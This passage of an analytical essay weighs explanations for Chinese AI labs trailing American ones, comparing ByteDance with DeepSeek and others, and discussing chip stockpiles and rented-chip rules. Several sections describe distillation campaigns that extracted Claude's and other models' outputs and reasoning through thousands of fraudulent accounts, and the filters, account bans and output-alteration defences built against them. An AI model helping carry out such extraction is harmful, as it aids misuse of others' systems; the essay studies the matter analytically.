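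Sales abroad help distinguish between two explanations for the gap, that Chinese customers are unwilling to pay and that Chinese labs lack chips. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside China in the first half of 2026, and Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue abroad since late 2025. These labs sell the same models in both markets and run them on the same limited supply of chips, so a chip shortage alone would not explain why most of their revenue comes from abroad. But the foreign market is much larger, which could also contribute to its share of revenue. Revenue per million tokens in each market would show how much less Chinese customers pay.

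## Chinese labs compared with one another

Chinese labs work under the same laws, sell in the same home market and face the same American chip controls. They differ in how many chips and how much money they have, and apparently in how much they copy American models. If one of these differences causes much of the lag behind the United States, it should also help explain why some Chinese labs are ahead of others.

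ByteDance and DeepSeek are the obvious pair to compare first. Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, with central estimates of 350,000 and 35,000 B300-equivalents and wide intervals around both. ByteDance is also much richer. But its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbids Seed to distil rival models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of distillation, but not ByteDance. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, adds that models from several of the smaller companies Anthropic named have overtaken ByteDance's.

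If all of this is true, a lab with plenty of chips and money has fallen behind labs that have less of both but copy more. That would favour the distillation explanation over the explanations based on compute and capital.

### Has ByteDance fallen behind?

ByteDance had the best Chinese model in March 2026, as measured by Arena score. According to CryptoRank, its Dola-Seed 2.0 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 39 points and was the Chinese model in Stanford's 2.7% comparison.

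Arena rewards answers that ordinary users like, and ByteDance, whose chatbot has more than 200 million daily users, has good reason to excel at producing them. Harder tests might have ranked Seed lower. When ByteDance released Seed 2.1 in June, it claimed the highest score on GDPval, a test of professional work, and said the model matched GPT-5.5 in three areas (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, roughly "ByteDance officially releases Doubao Seed 2.1"). GPT-5.5 was then two months old, which would imply a two-month lag. But DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro had also suggested a two-month lag, and CAISI's tests put it at eight months.

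Independent scores from the autumn are inconclusive. In early November, Artificial Analysis compared 15 models in six professional fields. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored between 49 and 58 across the fields, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored between 39 and 47. Zhipu and DeepSeek models scored about the same as Alibaba's. The comparison covered only a selection of models, so the absence of a ByteDance model is not evidence of a low score.

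The claim that rivals have overtaken ByteDance therefore rests mainly on press reports. The most persuasive detail is that Seed's own researchers seem to have believed it. After Kimi K3 came out, they argued for distillation because Moonshot had produced a stronger language model with less money and compute, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, a newsletter summary of a Chinese report by the journalist Luo Yihang. Seed's researchers could test both models themselves, so ByteDance is probably behind Moonshot, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months behind it is.

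### What the comparison would mean

If effective compute grows about fivefold a year, ten times the compute should put ByteDance about 17 months ahead of DeepSeek. No evidence suggests a lead of that size, so either the extra chips are not going into language models or something else cancels most of their effect. The capital explanation has the same problem.

The diffusion explanation predicts that all Chinese labs trail US labs by a similar time, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods. Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI lab, can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as anyone. ByteDance could therefore be slightly behind other Chinese labs under this explanation, but not far behind. The talent explanation can fit either result if the best researchers work elsewhere. Pekingnology describes ByteDance as having a larger talent pool than Moonshot, but a large team may still lack the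 few people who matter most.

The distillation explanation fits best, although it doesn't easily account for the timing. ByteDance's reported ban dates from 2023, so it was already in force when Seed had China's top model on Arena. A constant policy can't by itself explain why ByteDance was ahead in March and behind in July. Supporters would have to show that rivals copied more in those months, or that copying helps more with the agent and coding tasks on which Kimi K3 is strong.

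Distillation could determine which Chinese lab leads while a chip shortage keeps all of them behind the American labs. Seed's internal debates offer some support for this. Pekingnology reports that around the start of 2026, researchers at Seed saw American labs deploying Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B300), concluded that their own disadvantage had grown, and proposed distillation partly to make up for it. They apparently felt short of chips even though Seed had ten times DeepSeek's compute.

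### Where ByteDance's chips go

ByteDance uses its compute for much more than language models. Its video generator Seedance 2.0 ranked in the top two on two leading leaderboards, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, and Seed trained it on large numbers of Nvidia's H20 chips. A successor followed in July 2026. ByteDance also uses AI in advertising, search and recommendations, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

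Serving customers probably takes more. Caixin Global (2025) reported that ByteDance's Doubao models were processing over 30 trillion tokens a day in late September 2025. By June 2026 the figure was over 180 trillion. ByteDance doesn't publish the size of these models, but suppose that an average token uses 20 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter, the daily total is

2 × (20 × 10^9) × (180 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

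That is about three quarters of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, and ByteDance would use that much every day. At 30% utilisation, this would take about 110,000 B300s, nearly a third of Seed's estimated total if that total includes the chips that serve users. The true number could be much lower, because a service can reuse earlier calculations when many requests begin with the same text. It could also be higher, because the company needs spare chips for busy hours.

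DeepSeek has customers too, so this doesn't cancel the whole tenfold advantage. Even if DeepSeek used all its chips for language models, Seed would still use more unless it kept less than a tenth of its own for them, which seems unlikely. But Seed's real advantage is quite possibly only three- or fourfold, which would be worth 8 to 10 months instead of 17.

Some of the chips may also have arrived too recently to be of much use for models released in the spring. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reported in March that ByteDance had gained access to Blackwell chips by renting them from a company based in Malaysia.

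Seedance is evidence about talent. ByteDance reached the front in video with weaker chips than American developers had, so its researchers can evidently compete on a hard problem. However, OpenAI was retreating from video at the time, which left fewer strong competitors.

### Did ByteDance really abstain?

There is fairly good evidence that ByteDance has had a rule against distillation, because the company described one on the record in 2023, years before the current dispute. In AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models*, it said that a few engineers had used OpenAI's models for a small experimental model that it never launched. It said it had stopped this in April 2023 and barred GPT-generated text from its training data. It also said it had compared samples of its labelled data with OpenAI's outputs to catch contractors who were quietly using GPT to do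 their work.

It is less clear whether staff followed the rule. ByteDance was responding to a report in The Verge that Project Seed had relied on OpenAI's models for almost its entire development, including training. The Verge had obtained internal messages in which employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance's version is hard to reconcile with The Verge's, and if The Verge was right, staff widely ignored the rule at first.

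The recent reports depend on anonymous sources. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* relays an account from the Chinese outlet The Paper, and Luo and The Information each published their own. All three describe Zhang telling staff to accept short-term losses, but they may share sources. The Information's sources said ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok was one reason for the decision, while Luo's said TikTok had almost no influence on it. The motive matters because a company worried about the US government would have a reason to publicize its restraint.

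TechNode (2026) notes that the initial report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. According to Pekingnology, Seed may train new models on the outputs of its own older ones. Some researchers proposed a compromise: Seed would copy only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers. Zhang refused, and Seed then wrote its first explicit ban on copying models such as Kimi K3. Before that, some researchers may have thought open models were allowed. Seed 2.1 came out in June, before the explicit ban.

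Anthropic's silence about ByteDance is only limited evidence that ByteDance did not copy other companies' models. Anthropic can detect only the copying of its own models, and only if it can connect the accounts to a company. ByteDance could have used OpenAI's models, or Chinese open-weight models that had been trained on Claude's outputs, without Anthropic knowing.

These doubts reduce the value of the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ByteDance's falling behind has a probability of 0.7 if distillation is the main reason some Chinese labs do better than others, and 0.2 if compute is. The likelihood ratio is 3.5. Allowing for the chips that go to video and customers might raise the 0.2 to 0.4. If there is also a one-in-four chance that Seed did distil, and its falling behind would then have a probability of only 0.3 on the distillation explanation, the 0.7 becomes

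0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The ratio is then 1.5, which would move someone with even odds only to 60%.

### Other pairs of labs

ByteDance and DeepSeek differ in chips, money, products, openness and reported copying. With only one pair of labs, a factor that has no effect will still favour the leading lab about half the time. With four independent pairs, the chance that it favours the leading lab in every pair is only 1 in 16. But China has few leading labs, so the pairs would share labs and not be independent. ByteDance is the only major lab that reportedly doesn't copy, so every comparison between a lab that copies and one that doesn't also reflects anything else unusual about ByteDance.

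Pairs that match in most respects are more useful:

| Pair | Similar in | Different in | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Alibaba | Wealth, cloud business, many users | Alleged distillation | Independent scores on the same hard tests |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Training compute in late 2025, open weights | Size of their 2026 models | Kimi K3's token count |
| Moonshot and Xiaomi | Scores in April 2026 | Anthropic's accusations | Xiaomi's compute and training data |

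Alibaba is the best match for ByteDance because the two companies lead China's market for cloud-based AI models and both reportedly trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia. If ByteDance's Seed clearly trailed Alibaba on the same private tests, a shortage of chips or money would be an unlikely explanation, and Alibaba's alleged copying would be more likely.

In late 2025 three other labs came close to a natural experiment. Epoch AI estimates that they trained models with nearly equal compute and released them within seven weeks of one another:

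| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 22 December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 |

The largest difference between the three labs' scores is 2.8 points, or two to three months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, and the error ranges overlap. Labs with similar compute built similar models, as the compute explanation predicts. The diffusion explanation predicts this too, because the labs read one another's papers. Distillation might also have made the scores similar if all three labs copied the same American models, and Pekingnology lists all three among the companies Anthropic has accused of distillation.

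Xiaomi would be worth adding to the comparison. Its MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 at 54 points in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), two points above DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If outsiders could establish that Xiaomi had used no outputs from American models, its result would show that a Chinese lab can keep up without them. Xiaomi does not appear on Pekingnology's list, but the absence of an accusation doesn't establish that it used none.

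Neither wealth nor the alleged volume of copying explains Moonshot's lead over Alibaba. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Qwen3.8 Max by 7 to 11 points in every field in the November comparison, although Alibaba is far richer and allegedly had more exchanges with Claude than DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Moonshot may have copied better material, since a White House official has accused it of using Anthropic's latest model to train Kimi K3. Its model was also a few weeks newer, which may have helped, or its researchers may be better.

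ByteDance could soon provide a clearer test. In August it was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*, a page of headlines about the team. If ByteDance trains this model without distillation and takes a clear lead in China, that would indicate that a lab with enough chips doesn't need distillation. If it still trails smaller labs after a serious effort, a shortage of chips will be a poor explanation.

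### Where Chinese researchers train and what they earn

Testing the talent explanation requires evidence about people that doesn't depend on how good their models are. The easiest such evidence to find is where they were educated. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team at the time of R1 as "entirely educated in China", but later says that its founders and core technical staff are "largely" trained there. The difference matters because a few people who had worked at leading American labs could have brought back unpublished knowledge.

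Even "largely" counts against the strong version of the talent explanation, that only people trained in America can build a frontier model. It is less relevant to the version about unwritten know-how, which researchers would learn more at work than at university. A better measure would be the share of a model's authors who had previously worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, weighted by how much each contributed. Author lists and public career histories would show where most of them had worked. Weighting their contributions would be harder, because DeepSeek lists hundreds of contributors.

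Brookings also notes that China now awards more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States. But many of the strongest graduates leave, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, as Epoch AI notes. This fits the talent explanation, although it covers only researchers who went to the United States. If more of the best graduates now remain in China, as Brookings suggests, China loses less when most of the others stay abroad.

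Pay is the other common measure. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Part of the difference may come from American labs having more chips rather than better researchers. A researcher who makes training 1% more efficient saves $10 million a year at a lab that spends $1 billion on compute, but $1 million at a lab that spends $100 million, so the first lab can afford to pay more for the same person.

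Know-how can also affect how well a lab uses its chips. A former ByteDance engineer quoted by index.vn said that Google could finish a round of training in three months, while ByteDance needed about six. The engineer blamed weaker infrastructure and data as well as limited access to chips. Measuring chip utilisation would help separate these causes. If ByteDance achieved about 40% on its largest runs, as DeepSeek did for V3, it would probably be slower because it had too few chips per run. If it achieved only about 20%, engineering would be the more likely problem, although slow links between export-compliant chips could also lower the figure.

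### When a researcher changes labs

The most informative event would be a leading researcher's move from an American lab to a Chinese one whose compute is known. If rare know-how is what Chinese labs lack, the new employer's models should improve more than those of similar labs that hired nobody. The estimate is

effect = (lab's score after − before) − (other labs' score after − before).

Subtracting the other labs' progress removes improvements that all the labs made. The comparison should also skip the first model after the move, because its design may already have been settled. If a full round of development takes six months, the effect might not be visible for a year.

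Suppose the hiring lab gained 12 points on the ECI over that year and similar labs gained 9. The effect would be 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace. But if the hiring lab's compute had also grown 1.5 times as much as the others', that alone could account for it. With effective compute growing fivefold a year and scores rising by 14 points, a factor of 1.5 is worth

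14 × ln(1.5) / ln(5) ≈ 3.5 points.

The test is therefore of little use unless the analyst knows the labs' compute to within much less than a factor of 1.5. A 3-point effect is also small compared with the uncertainty in any one score. For example, Epoch AI's interval for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max runs from 150.8 to 160.4. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and would cancel in a comparison, but an analyst would still want several such moves.

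Recent hiring at Tencent shows how badly compute can confound the test. DoNews reported in April 2026 that more than 70 people had left ByteDance's Seed team within about a year and that 30 of them had joined Tencent to work on AI infrastructure. Their move could test whether a strong group of engineers improves its new employer's models, but not whether American know-how makes the difference, because they came from a Chinese lab. However, Tencent's capital spending also rose more than sixfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If its next models are much better, the new engineers and the new chips will both be plausible reasons.

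This is probably not a coincidence. Infrastructure engineers make thousands of chips work together, so a company hires them when it expects to get chips, and they have more reason to join a company that expects them. Compute also helps draw Chinese researchers to America, as Wang notes in Freedom Frequency. Where researchers can choose where to work, staff and chips tend to rise together, so an analyst who ignores chips will overestimate the effect of staff.

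This problem is much smaller when researchers move for unrelated reasons. For example, someone who returns to China because an American visa has expired did not time the move to match a chip delivery. Ideally, the researcher would also join a lab that had already fixed its compute budget for the year.

Departures also help separate the effects of talent and chips, because a researcher who leaves takes know-how but no chips. ByteDance's Seed team lost seven core researchers in 2025 by November, some of them to Meta and Apple. If ByteDance's language models got worse relative to Alibaba's while ByteDance's chip supply held steady, that would be some evidence that such researchers are hard to replace. It would not be conclusive, since good researchers also tend to leave teams that are already doing badly.

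How long a lab's lead lasts would help separate talent from diffusion. A new hire who brings a method others can copy should give the lab a lead of only a few months. If the lab stays ahead through several generations of models without gaining extra compute, it more likely has something its rivals cannot get from its papers.

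## The 2026 restrictions on distillation

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distill. If distillation is what keeps Chinese labs close behind, the next Chinese models should lag further behind. How much further depends on how much compute distillation saves and on whether Chinese developers can find another model to distill.

### What a copy keeps

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI lists the results by size:

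| Model | Active parameters (billions) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen copy | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen copy | 14 | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen copy | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen copy | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, even the smallest copy kept 86% of R1's score. GPQA's science questions each have four answer choices, so guessing scores 25% on average. The largest copy kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%. A small model can probably imitate a way of working through mathematics problems, but it has less room to store facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled, are also weak at recalling knowledge.

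The savings in compute differ just as much. To reach the same score without distillation, a developer would need several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. Judging distillation by mathematics alone would therefore greatly overstate its benefit. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, for a broad set of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

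That guess fits the size of the gap well. Chinese developers trail by four to nine months, not the 17 that a tenfold shortage of compute should cause, so something is recovering 8 to 13 months. With effective compute growing fivefold a year, a saving by a factor of s is worth

months = 12 × ln(s) / ln(5),

so a threefold saving recovers eight months and a sixfold saving 13. Distillation could account for the whole difference. So could better engineering, or a decision to put more of the available chips into the best models.

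The kind of output also matters, because student models learn more from a model's full written reasoning than from the summaries that are usually all American companies show customers. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, the public test of software repair. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% and students trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (roughly, "Anthropic reports progress against distillation"). That 8.6-point difference is larger than the seven-point difference between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same test. OpenAI also found that exact reasoning teaches more than summaries in coding and defensive security, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

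### The accusations and the replies

In February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese labs had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the messages to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that this campaign produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

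By September, Anthropic had named seven labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It suspected nearly 200 million exchanges in total, according to Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026). Copying may have grown twelvefold since February, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it or counted more doubtful cases. The seven labs include Xiaomi, so it is no longer a promising example of a lab that kept up without American outputs.

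Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic's most revealing claim is that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is right, MiniMax thought the newest outputs were more valuable than the ones it was already collecting, as the distillation explanation would suggest.

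Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for export controls, and it uses the accusations to defend the controls. It argues that fast Chinese progress is not evidence that the controls have failed, because the progress depends in significant part on copied American capabilities. It also argues that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. Both claims may be true, but together they make it hard to say what Chinese success would count as evidence against the controls.

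In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, describing distillation as the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records, so their advisory isn't clearly independent confirmation. Oddly, its list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5's release. Their list for Moonshot also oddly includes an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download.

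Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless, said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the same newspaper. DeepSeek said earlier that it did not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into V3's pre-training, but that statement doesn't address Claude or the later stages of training.

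Anthropic objects to competitors using its models without permission. The ministry's defence that everyone distils largely fails to address this objection, because American labs mostly distil their own models. Whether the unauthorised use is theft is a legal question, and the answer doesn't affect the explanation of the lag. That explanation depends on how much the models' outputs helped the competitors.

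### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence that copying is common, because the researchers had no reason to invent it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

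In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then scored and refined this material for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including some at the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming work.

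A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A lab pays once for the answer to a hard question and can train on it many times. This supports the view that distillation partly replaces chips.

But these examples are weak evidence about the best Chinese models, because they involve modest amounts of data and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not direct companies to copy American models. Reuters' sources also disagree about how much distillation narrowed the gap. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

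### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Chinese models have sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT or Claude, but this does not prove copying. ChatGPT conversations have spread across the web since late 2022, and a model trained on web pages learns that "I am ChatGPT" is a common reply when someone asks which model is speaking.

A lab that copied deliberately could also delete the name "ChatGPT" from its data or train its model to give its own name. Suppose the probability that a model calls itself ChatGPT in testing is 0.3 if the lab copied deliberately and 0.2 if the model picked up the phrase from the web (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the name would still not show how much the copying helped.

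Shared mistakes are better evidence of distillation than shared correct answers, which good models should have in common anyway. Suppose two models both get the same 300 four-option questions wrong. If they chose among the three wrong options at random, they would pick the same one about 100 times. But some wrong options are likely picks for any model, so unrelated models might agree on 160. An analyst therefore has to measure agreement between many other pairs of models before treating agreement on, say, 180 as suspicious.

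If a Chinese model makes the same unusual errors as Claude Fable 5, and neither earlier Chinese models nor other American models make them, the errors are less likely to have come from the web. But the model could have learned them from another Chinese company's open-weight model.

American companies could get much stronger evidence of copying. The three agencies advise them to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. A company could also give those accounts text with a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. If the pattern later appeared in a Chinese model, and the company had sent it to no one else, coincidence would be very unlikely. Even this would only show that copying took place. Measuring how many months copying saves Chinese developers would require observing what happens when it stops.

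### The autumn defences

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new measures had reduced the amount of data that distillers harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%, according to *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added automatic filters that block attempts to extract it, raised the cost of repeated attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing paid requests totaling trillions of tokens.

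OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's percentage describes simulated attacks, and real distillers may find others. Anthropic's is based on real traffic, but the company can count only the copying it detects. That count would fall if some distillers learned to avoid detection, even though they were still collecting data. Anthropic describes its figure as early evidence.

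The defences also protect reasoning more than answers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens were extracted. A lab that can still collect answers and summaries loses only part of the benefit. In Anthropic's experiment the loss was 8.6 points, but how far the students trained on summaries had risen above their starting score would matter more.

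Even a 99% cut may leave a lot of data, so the percentage is less decisive than it sounds. If MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens in 13 million exchanges, as Epoch AI suggests is possible, each exchange averaged about 7,700 tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion. A 90% cut would leave 120 billion, and a 99% cut would leave 12 billion, three times the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. However, much of each exchange may be useless for training, and agent skills probably need more varied data than R1's mathematics did.

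### What the next models should show

Two dates help estimate when an effect could appear. Claude Fable 5 was in use by 11 June 2026, when Willison (2026) wrote *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The US agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of Fable 5 data. If they are right, copied outputs reached a finished model in about five weeks, which is too short for pre-training but long enough for a late round of fine-tuning.

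The first models affected by the October defences could therefore have appeared by late November. They are unlikely to show much effect, because labs can still train on data they collected earlier. A lab that stored millions of exchanges with Claude Opus 4.7 can keep using them, although the data becomes less valuable as American models improve. Training a new base model and then running new reinforcement learning on it takes about six months, so the first informative releases should appear from April 2027 onward. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is too early to be informative.

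The explanations predict different results for those models:

| Explanation | Lag after the loss of American outputs | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Grows a little | Labs with few chips |
| Talent | Hardly changes | None expected |
| Capital | Grows a little | Labs with little money |
| Diffusion | Hardly changes | New kinds of task, if hidden reasoning gave clues to new methods |
| Distillation | Grows steadily for months | Labs that copied most; coding and agent tasks |

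The lag can't grow by more than a month each month unless Chinese models get worse. By April 2027 the October defences could have added six months at most. If distillation gives a threefold saving, the growth should stop at about eight months, because Chinese labs can still advance using their own compute. Under a more extreme version of the distillation explanation, in which Chinese labs can't advance at all without something to copy, the lag would keep growing.

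Labs might make up some of the loss with more reinforcement learning. The American coding company Cognition used it to train Kimi K3 further. On Cognition's own coding test, the model's score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, just below Claude Fable 5.1's 50.9%, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of work at the command line, its score rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, still far below Fable 5.1's 55.8%. A Chinese lab would need spare chips to do the same, so losing distillation should hurt most where chips are also short. That would make the two explanations harder to separate.

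SCSP's ECI scores from before the defences are 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of about four months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Terminal-Bench 4 is a useful second measure because no model is near its ceiling. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

### The turn to Gemini

In early December, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from Google's latest models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), citing the same report, says two people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions described the company as banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The story comes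 from one outlet and relies on unnamed sources, but it is plausible, and Anthropic had warned in October that distillers would move to less protected models.

The move is some evidence that Chinese labs find distillation valuable. It doesn't show that distillation is the main reason the lag is short, because a lab short of chips would also want distillation as a substitute for them.

It weakens the test more. Suppose, as before, that losing distillation has a 0.8 probability of noticeably lengthening the lag if distillation is the main cause, and 0.2 if compute is. An unchanged lag would then favour compute by 4 to 1. If labs can learn from Gemini instead, those probabilities might fall to 0.4 and 0.15, and an unchanged lag would favour compute by only 1.4 to 1 (0.85 to 0.6). Supporters of the distillation explanation could reasonably say that the copying had never stopped.

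Even with the lower probabilities, a longer lag would favour distillation by 2.7 to 1, provided that the November rule on rented chips did not cause it. So the switch to Gemini mainly makes the distillation explanation harder to refute. How much harder depends on how good a teacher Gemini is. Faisal says the reported gains from copying it have been limited so far, which would make the test more useful than estimated here.

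### Repairing the test

The simplest fix would be for Google to introduce defences as strict as Anthropic's and publish the date. Chinese labs would then have no leading American model that was easy to copy, and the test could restart from that date. Companies with weaker models would matter less, since a lab gains little from distilling a model no better than its own. Faisal also mentions a report that Moonshot has begun using Meta's models, so stricter defences at Google alone might not be enough.

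Until then, analysts can compare labs' progress in different skills. If Gemini is weaker than Claude at long programming tasks but as good at science questions, labs that switched to Gemini should fall behind in programming but not in science. A chip shortage should slow progress in both, though it may also slow progress on long programming tasks more. Analysts would have to choose the tests before the new models appear, using the American models' scores to identify where Gemini is weaker.

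Comparing Chinese labs would also help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each give a neutral auditor their monthly counts of suspected exchanges for every Chinese lab, along with their confidence in each attribution. The auditor could then see which labs had lost most of their supply and which had replaced it. ByteDance reportedly forbids distillation. If it does abstain, it would be a useful control, because its lag should not change when the other labs lose access.

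An American company could make the best measurement without relying on Chinese labs, by training four copies of one open-weight base model with equal compute. One copy would learn from a frontier model's full reasoning, another from summaries of it, a third from answers alone, and the fourth from no other model. Each would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the company would compare them on a broad set of held-out tests. Anthropic has already done part of this on a single benchmark.

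If the fourth copy needed three times the compute to match the first, Epoch AI's guess would be about right. The other two copies would show how much of that compute a lab could still save without seeing the reasoning. If those numbers were published before April 2027, both sides could predict how many months of delay the defences should cause.

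## Chip stockpiles and the 2026 rule on rented chips

In November 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation, the US government restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad. Earlier chip controls were poor tests of the compute explanation because Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each one, so any shortage arrived late and gradually. Companies can't stockpile rented computing time, so the new rule could be a better test.

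### What the stockpiles held

Chips that a company bought before a ban keep working after it. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them slowed down to comply with American rules. This stock has no set expiry date. It loses value as American labs move to faster chips, but Chinese buyers were still bidding up the price of servers with old A100s in June 2026.

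The stock can also grow. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, made licences to sell certain chips to China easier to get. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, built up two other stocks. The first consisted of dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million of them for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company in breach of the export rules. RAND estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of about a million Nvidia H100s.

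The second stock was of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the United States announcing a restriction in December 2024 and enforcing it.

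| Stock | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | No end date | Still in use; new licences and smuggling add to it |
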